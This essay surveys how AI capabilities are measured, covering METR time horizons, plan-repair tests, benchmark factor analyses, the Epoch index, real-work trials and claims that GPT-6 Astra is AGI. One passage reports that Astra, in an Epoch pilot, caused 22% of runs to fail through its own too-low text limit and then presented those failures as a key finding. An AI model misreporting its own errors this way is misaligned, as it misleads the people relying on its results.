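Real projects have less tidy rules than puzzles. The most widely used measure of long work comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model has an even chance of success. METR fits a curve to the results of many tasks, mostly in software. Its shape is roughly:

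chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ horizon)ˢ)

The exponent s controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If s is 1 and the horizon is two hours, the model has a 20% chance on an eight-hour task and an 80% chance on a half-hour one. The horizon describes how long the task takes a person, and the model may finish much faster.

In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about 50 minutes. METR's tasks soon became too short to measure later models. METR (2026) expanded the set to 228 tasks, but only 31 took people eight hours or more, and by May METR considered any horizon above 16 hours unreliable. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a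 person about a working week, and that the length of tasks leading models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

The trend in time horizons is more certain than their exact lengths. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's earlier data with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. A horizon estimated at 40 hours could then be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

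Task length is also an uneven guide to difficulty. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard for AI systems as 30-minute tasks, but difficulty rises steadily beyond that. METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Since these tasks were similar in length, something else must explain much of the difference.

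Success on METR's long tasks could come from planning, but it could also come from knowledge of a programming language or skill at finding errors. METR excludes jobs that split into unrelated pieces, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not count as a thousand-hour task. But its typical long task is repairing a complex system in which each fix exposes another fault. An agent can make progress on such a task by fixing the current fault, without planning any further ahead.

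The newer tasks also include work where success is a matter of judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models may have failed to choose a worthwhile goal rather than failed to plan towards one.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) offers evidence from real work, namely the tasks that the company's researchers hand to AI agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the estimated success rates without human help:

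| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

If a task twice as long were just two shorter tasks in a row, with independent chances of success, the October success rate for the longer tasks would be 0.46 × 0.46, or 21%. The actual rate was 35%, which suggests that length alone didn't cause most failures. Agents may recover from mistakes, or researchers may delegate long tasks only when they look suitable. The Rundown AI notes that the mix of tasks changed between March and October, so better delegation could also explain part of the improvement.

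Agents' success varies greatly with the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring model training, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). An agent can monitor a training run for hours by checking the same few numbers, so a high score on those tasks may not require much planning. The coding failures aren't clear evidence of poor planning either, because they could come from gaps in technical knowledge.

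These internal results look much weaker than METR's. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at 80% reliability, METR-style horizons projected from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal data suggest. Part of the gap is probably because real work is messier than benchmark tasks. An 80% standard is also very sensitive to impossible tasks. If more than a fifth of the delegated tasks can't be done by anyone, no agent can reach 80% at any length, however well it plans.

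### The claim of no progress

Good evidence suggests that language models have become more capable of hierarchical planning, though some sceptics say they have made no progress at all. The models went from solving none of Corrêa and colleagues' problems to about two-thirds, whether or not the problems used familiar names, and their success on multi-hour research tasks has risen. Astra's near-perfect play in unfamiliar games also required planning.

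A narrower version of the claim has more support, because none of these results shows that the models planned at several levels. A system can't find a thousand-step plan by trying every sequence, so it must use a shortcut. The shortcut could be a set of subgoals, but a search with a good heuristic can also find long plans without any coarse plan. The written puzzles also leave out the lowest levels of physical action, so a model can plan a dinner in words without working out how a robot's fingers should hold the whisk.

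### A test of plan repair

A more direct test is to change one low-level condition while the system is carrying out its plan. Someone who planned in levels knows what each step is for, so they can replace a step with another that serves the same purpose. Suppose the host opens the cream for the cake filling at five o'clock and finds that it has gone off. The sensible repair is to use jam, rather than use the spoiled cream, replace the lasagne with a stew or postpone the dinner.

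The tester needs several changes, because a system that always makes the smallest possible repair could otherwise pass:

| Change at five o'clock | What it affects | Good response |
|---|---|---|
| The cream is sour | The cake filling | Use jam and leave the rest alone |
| The oven breaks | The lasagne and the cake | Change both dishes and still eat at seven |
| The napkins are the wrong colour | Nothing important | Change nothing |

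The first measure is whether the system still achieves the overall goal. The second is how much of the unaffected plan survives:

share preserved = unaffected steps kept ÷ unaffected steps remaining

If the cream turns out to be sour when six unaffected steps remain, and the system rewrites three of them, it has kept 50% of the unaffected steps. The tester should count a step as unaffected only if it still works after the change and fits the best available way to repair the plan.

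Replanning everything is sometimes reasonable, because a fast computer may be able to make a new plan in almost no time, and the new plan may be better. The tester should therefore build in realistic drawbacks to changing the plan. For example, a friend may already be on the way with a salad to go with the lasagne, so changing the main dish would waste the salad. The system should know about these drawbacks before it starts.

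As a control, testers can give a fresh copy of the system the five o'clock situation as a new problem, stating at the outset that the cream is sour. If it fails there too, it may not know that jam can replace cream. If it succeeds there but fails during the original task, the problem lies in noticing the change, remembering the plan or revising it. Announcing the change in some runs and leaving the system to discover it in others would separate failures to notice the change from the other two. The harness should keep the original plan available in every run, so that testers don't mistake lost notes for poor planning.

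The tester can also give some copies a correct coarse plan and let the rest make their own. If the supplied plan greatly improves the results, the system can fill in details but has trouble making the coarse plan itself. A serious evaluation should replace the dinner with a simulated job that has invented materials and rules, because most language models were trained on thousands of recipes and can already handle details such as the sour cream.

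## Whether a general system needs all of them

The usual case for calling these capacities necessary reasons from tasks to functions. For hierarchical planning, it goes like this:

1. A general system has to succeed reliably at a wide range of tasks.
2. Some of those tasks, such as organising a conference, have many parts that affect one another.
3. No system can succeed reliably at such tasks unless it can decide the broad steps, fill in the details and repair the plan when something changes.
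4. A general system therefore needs hierarchical planning.

Changing the second and third steps gives a similar argument for each of the other seven capacities. The logic is sound, so anyone who doubts the conclusion has to doubt a premise.

### How wide the range has to be

The first premise is vague until someone specifies the range of tasks. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued that AGI had already arrived, because language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, explains that Agüera y Arcas treats generality and skill as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator, for example, is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models were general but barely articulate. GPT-3.5, a model of that period, solved none of the 360 planning problems in Corrêa and colleagues'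 test, so by this definition a system can be general without hierarchical planning.

Hendrycks and colleagues set a much higher standard, the abilities of a well-educated adult. Adults run long projects and deal with unfamiliar problems, so the argument that a general system needs all of the capacities is stronger under this standard. Ben Goertzel, an early AGI researcher whom Musser interviewed, calls the human level "an arbitrary point". He is right that it isn't a natural limit, but any other standard would also be somebody's choice. So a claim that a capacity is necessary is incomplete unless it specifies the tasks the system must perform.

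The range also determines whether a system without a body needs naive physics. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out movement and touch to measure the mind, but they still ask what happens to a dropped bottle. A text-only assistant may have to explain how to load a van with a piano, a mattress and a crate of glasses, or judge whether an insurance claim describes a possible accident. Both tasks require expectations about weight, support and breakage. The assistant may not need to spot impossible events in videos. GPT-5.4 was only slightly better than chance at that when asked directly, yet it solved nearly every scrambled-alphabet puzzle. A system could do without naive physics if it only proved theorems, but then it would not be general.

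### Tools, search and memory

The third premise rules out any other way of doing the job, and for some capacities this is false. Language models that can repeat 20 digits perfectly don't need to chunk them. The other capacities have possible substitutes too, though each has limits:

| Capacity | Possible substitute | Where the substitute fails |
|---|---|---|
| Chunking | Storing every item separately | Memory or space for notes runs short |
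| Heuristics | Comparing every option | There are too many options or too little time |
| Analogical reasoning | Direct knowledge of the new situation | Nobody has written about the problem |
| Transfer learning | Training on every task in advance | Nobody foresaw the task |
| Naive physics | A physics simulator | The system describes the scene wrongly |
| Counterfactual and modal reasoning | Averages from repeated trials | The question is about one particular case |
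| Multi-aspect reasoning | A program that checks every combination | Nobody can write the criteria down as rules |
| Hierarchical planning | Solving one problem at a time | An early choice rules out a later one |

Even a vast memory fills up quickly if a system stores answers instead of working them out. A table of the sums of two ten-digit numbers needs (9 × 10⁹)² entries, or about 8 × 10¹⁹, and one more digit in each number multiplies that by 100. A short procedure for addition can compute all of these sums. Storing an answer for every situation has the same problem, because situations combine in even more ways than digits do.

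Tools are better substitutes, but a model still has to know when and how to use them. Suppose someone asks a model with a physics simulator whether a shelf will hold an aquarium. The simulator can calculate the forces, but the model needs enough naive physics to describe the scene, including that the water weighs far more than the glass and that the strength of the wall matters. If the model leaves out the wall, the simulator could show the shelf holding when it would actually pull loose.

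Whether a tool replaces a capacity or supplies it depends on whether the tool counts as part of the system. Burnell and colleagues would include a built-in calculator, pointing out that the human brain also has modules with different functions. They acknowledge that, awkwardly, a model then seems to become more intelligent when someone improves its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Hendrycks and colleagues instead want tests that a system can't pass by using one ability to compensate for the lack of another. Their approach is better for finding out what a model lacks, but a reliable substitute is as good as the capacity itself for someone deciding whether to give a system a job.

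The AI researcher Joscha Bach objects to making up for a lack of intelligence with sheer quantity. Musser reports that Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person and have read less. This is close to Chollet's emphasis on efficiency. A system can have a practical capacity without that kind of efficiency, unless it becomes too slow or expensive to do the task at all.

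### Whether the claim is true by definition

Another problem with defining capacities by function is that it makes the third premise trivially true. If hierarchical planning means whatever ability lets a system finish long, complicated projects, the premise is only that a system can't finish such projects unless it can finish them.

We can avoid the circularity by measuring the capacity with one set of tasks and using the result to predict success on different ones. For example, systems that fail the dinner test of plan repair should also struggle to reorganise a building project when a delivery is late. If they don't, the test is measuring something that building projects don't require. Defining the capacity by its mechanism would also avoid the circularity, but it is a weaker solution because there is little reason to believe a claim such as "every general system stores a list of subgoals".

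Burnell and colleagues expect a significant weakness in any of their ten faculties to show up in real work, which is a hypothesis of this kind. A single system that scored badly on one faculty and still did everything most people can do would be strong evidence against it. The need for chunking already looks doubtful by the same standard, at least for systems with plenty of memory. The case for hierarchical planning is harder to judge, because an agent can finish some long repair jobs by fixing one fault after another.

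### The bitter lesson and human-centred bias

Richard Sutton, who helped introduce options in reinforcement learning, has also argued against building human knowledge into AI. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", he concludes from 70 years of research that general methods that use more computation, especially search and learning, work best in the end. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. Sutton finds the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision, where built-in knowledge helped at first but later held progress back.

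Sutton's essay gives a good reason not to build a general system out of eight hand-written modules, and Cyc is the kind of project he warns against. But researchers can test for a capacity without building it in. V-JEPA learned some naive physics from video alone, which fits Sutton's argument and shows that naive physics is sensible to test for.

The lesson does raise a doubt about how the lists divide up the mind. If nobody designs a system's parts, they may not match the ones psychologists have found in people. Language may be an example. People with brain damage can lose the ability to speak or understand words and still do mathematics, play chess or compose music. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that language models have no such clean separation between language and reasoning. He calls language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader ability.

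The choice of capacities can also be criticised as human-centred. Hendrycks and colleagues base their list on people because people are the only example of general intelligence, but one example is weak evidence about what every general system must have. The list of eight may include abilities that machines don't need, such as chunking to get around a small short-term memory. It may also omit abilities that matter more to machines than to people, such as combining the work of a thousand copies of the same system.

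One reply is that even a nonhuman system would have to do human tasks. People designed kitchens, contracts and school timetables, so any system that deals with them will face the same problems people do. This argument works well for functions such as planning around a deadline, but it doesn't show that a machine must perform those functions with the same internal parts as a person, or that the same list would suit a system built for work no human has ever done.

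### One factor or many

If the capacities are separate inside language models, some models should be good at one and poor at another. Researchers look for such patterns by applying factor analysis to the scores of many models. *AI Cartography*, a study of how benchmarks relate to one another, sets out two extreme possibilities. *AI Cartography* (2026) first describes a model in which each benchmark measures its own ability and the scores don't correlate at all. In the other, a single general factor explains everything the scores have in common:

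score = loading × general factor + remainder

Models that rank highly on one benchmark usually rank highly on another. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks.

Ryan Burnell led the first factor study of language models, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023). According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), the study covered 29 models and found three distinct but related factors: comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. The correlation between comprehension and reasoning was 0.51. In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac reported a stronger general factor, which accounted for 65.6% of the variance in scores, and a second, narrower factor for reading, writing and specialised knowledge.

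Newer studies have found single factors that account for even more of the variance. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor accounted for 75% across 156 models and ten benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports 79.4% across 12 benchmarks. Each benchmark contributes one unit of variance, and the first component accounts for 9.53 of the 12 units. In random data, the first component would exceed 1.79 units only 5% of the time.

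The studies used different models, benchmarks and methods, so the change from three factors to one doesn't show that abilities have merged. None of the studies was designed to separate the eight capacities. A common factor in tests of mathematics, science and coding doesn't show whether analogical reasoning and planning are separate.

Benchmark scores also show signs of a second dimension. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component accounts for about half the variance, and the second is of borderline statistical significance. Models that score high on the second component are relatively good at working as agents and relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest were all Claude models, which gave the component its name. They did relatively badly on VPCT, a benchmark in which a model looks at a picture and predicts which bucket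 a ball will fall into. This is a small hint that naive physics, at least when it depends on vision, can lag behind other abilities.

### Why one factor need not mean one mechanism

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability affects performance on every task, so improving it makes a model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers improve each one because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

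Four invented models show how this can happen:

| Model | Year | Planning | Analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2023 | 20 | 30 |
| B | 2023 | 30 | 20 |
| C | 2026 | 80 | 90 |
| D | 2026 | 90 | 80 |

The correlation between planning and analogy is 0.95 across all four models, but within each year, the model that plans better is worse at analogy. The overall correlation arises because developers improved both abilities between 2023 and 2026. Epoch AI warns of the same problem with its own correlations, since some benchmarks have results for models released years apart, and those models would rank similarly on almost any test.

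A general factor can also appear when tests share some of their processes but no process is common to all of them. Suppose planning depends equally on remembering and searching, analogy on remembering and comparing, and fault-finding on searching and comparing. Each pair of tests shares one of its two processes, so if the three processes vary independently, each pair has a correlation of 0.5. A single factor with a loading of √0.5 (about 0.71) on every test reproduces all three correlations exactly. The first component accounts for 67% of the variance, which is about the share that Ilić and Gignac found, even though no single process explains it here. Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway's process overlap theory offers a similar account of general intelligence in people.

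Model size is one likely shared cause. In the 2023 study, comprehension correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of parameters, so size could account for about half of its variation. Ilić and Gignac found that size explained only a quarter of the variation in their general factor.

Lexin Zhou and colleagues avoid some of these problems by starting with the tasks. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) uses 18 rubrics to rate how much of each ability a question requires, so the ratings don't depend on which models are in the sample. *Scales++* (2025), which builds on this method, has GPT-4o rate each question from 0 to 5 on abilities such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and understanding other minds. A model that can usually handle questions at level 4 for logic but only level 2 for understanding other minds will probably fail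 a question that needs level 1 logic and level 4 understanding of other minds, however high its average is.

Zhou and colleagues report that such ratings predict success well on new questions, including questions from unfamiliar benchmarks. This makes a detailed profile useful, but it doesn't show that the abilities have separate mechanisms, because the researchers chose the scales. A more direct test would be to train separate copies of one model on planning, analogies and something unrelated, and test each copy on all three. If planning practice improved performance on analogies about as much as analogy practice did, and unrelated practice didn't, the two capacities would probably share a mechanism.

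### Averages and minimums

Even if the abilities are separate, someone comparing systems may want a single score. The right way to combine the scores depends on what the person wants to know. Suppose one system scores 90 on nine abilities and 0 on the tenth, while another scores 81 on all ten:

| Combined score | Nine at 90, one at 0 | All ten at 81 | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 81 | 81 | How well does it do across abilities? |
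| Minimum | 0 | 81 | How bad is its worst weakness? |
| Product, as a percentage | 0% | 12% | How often would it finish a job that needs all ten? |

The last row treats each score as an independent chance of success, so the second system's result is 0.81¹⁰, or 12%. If every task needed just one ability and all ten came up equally often, the average would be the better measure, and both systems would succeed 81% of the time.

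The average and the minimum both depend on how the list divides abilities. Splitting mathematics into three entries would count it three times in the average. The minimum doesn't have this problem, but one irrelevant entry can determine it. For example, a tax adviser with no sense of rhythm would score 0 on a list that included music. An error in measuring the weakest ability also changes the minimum by the full size of the error, whereas averaging ten scores reduces it to a tenth. The minimum is therefore most useful when every entry is necessary and the tests are reliable.

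Real work is often all or nothing. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes AA-Briefcase, a benchmark in which models attempt office projects using thousands of files such as emails and meeting transcripts. Claude Fable 5 met a larger share of the individual criteria than any other model, but it met all of them on only 3% of tasks. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model met half the criteria.

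### Epoch's index and real work

The Epoch Capabilities Index, the best-known single score for AI models, goes further than an average. Its method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) and estimates each model's ability together with each benchmark's difficulty:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

The slope describes how sharply a benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If its ability is 10 points higher and the slope is 0.1, it should score 73%. Models that have taken both an old benchmark and a new one put the two on the same scale, so a model that has taken only the old one can be compared with a model that has taken only the new one.

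Epoch AI fixed the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. In principle, a gain of 10 points means the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the size of these steps depends on the statistical model's assumptions, as it does with IQ. So the ranking of models is easier to defend than the exact distances between them.

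A single overall score also doesn't show how a model's ability differs between subjects. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra scored 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Astra scored 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. The overall ranking would mislead someone choosing a model to write software.

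Epoch AI has checked the index against its own employees' work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results as they would a person's work. In October, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both met 65% of the requirements on average. The researchers still counted this as failure, since they would have rejected or revised the same work from an employee. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the text limit too low for the models it was testing, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

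Newer models also fell short. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard for employees, not even the two at the top of the index.

The October results are consistent with the index, which put the two leaders only 2 points apart. But the index ranks models against one another, so first place doesn't mean a model is good enough for a job. Its benchmarks may also leave out something that matters at work, since benchmarks are often limited to tasks that are easy to grade. Hong and colleagues found in October that models did better on clearly defined tasks than on those requiring judgment. All this evidence comes from one organisation, whose tasks fall into only a few categories, so models might come closer to the standard or fall further short at another employer.

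The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results on a wider test, the Remote Labor Index, which consists of paid freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges compare each result with a professional's work and decide whether a client would accept it. Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% of the projects, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the benchmark came out. The projects also require specialised software and file formats, so a failure doesn't necessarily mean a capacity is missing.

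### Proposed tests and GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived with GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, said that he personally thought "we're there". The AGI Society, an organisation of AGI researchers, points out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither gave a definition or a test. It therefore compared Astra's published results with tests that researchers had proposed over the years.

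The results covered a wide range of tasks, including mathematics, computer use, programming and the games of ARC-AGI-3. The society also warned against combining the achievements of different systems. An unreleased OpenAI model had produced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and Astra's part was to formalise and verify it. The proof is therefore evidence of what OpenAI's systems can do together, but not of what Astra can discover by itself.

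The proposed tests also differ in how much failure they allow. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage chose ten very different tasks and said that success on at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. Their rule is stricter than averaging the scores, because excellent work on one task can't make up for failure on another, but more lenient than requiring success on all ten.

For two of the oldest tests, Alan Turing's Imitation Game and the Lovelace Test, the society listed evidence only from earlier GPT models, not Astra. In the Imitation Game, a machine tries to hold a conversation as a person would. The Lovelace Test requires a system to create something that its designers can't explain from its design. An earlier model's success in the Imitation Game is reasonable evidence that Astra could do as well. Success on the Lovelace Test is weaker evidence, because the result depends on the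 particular system's design and on what its designers can explain.
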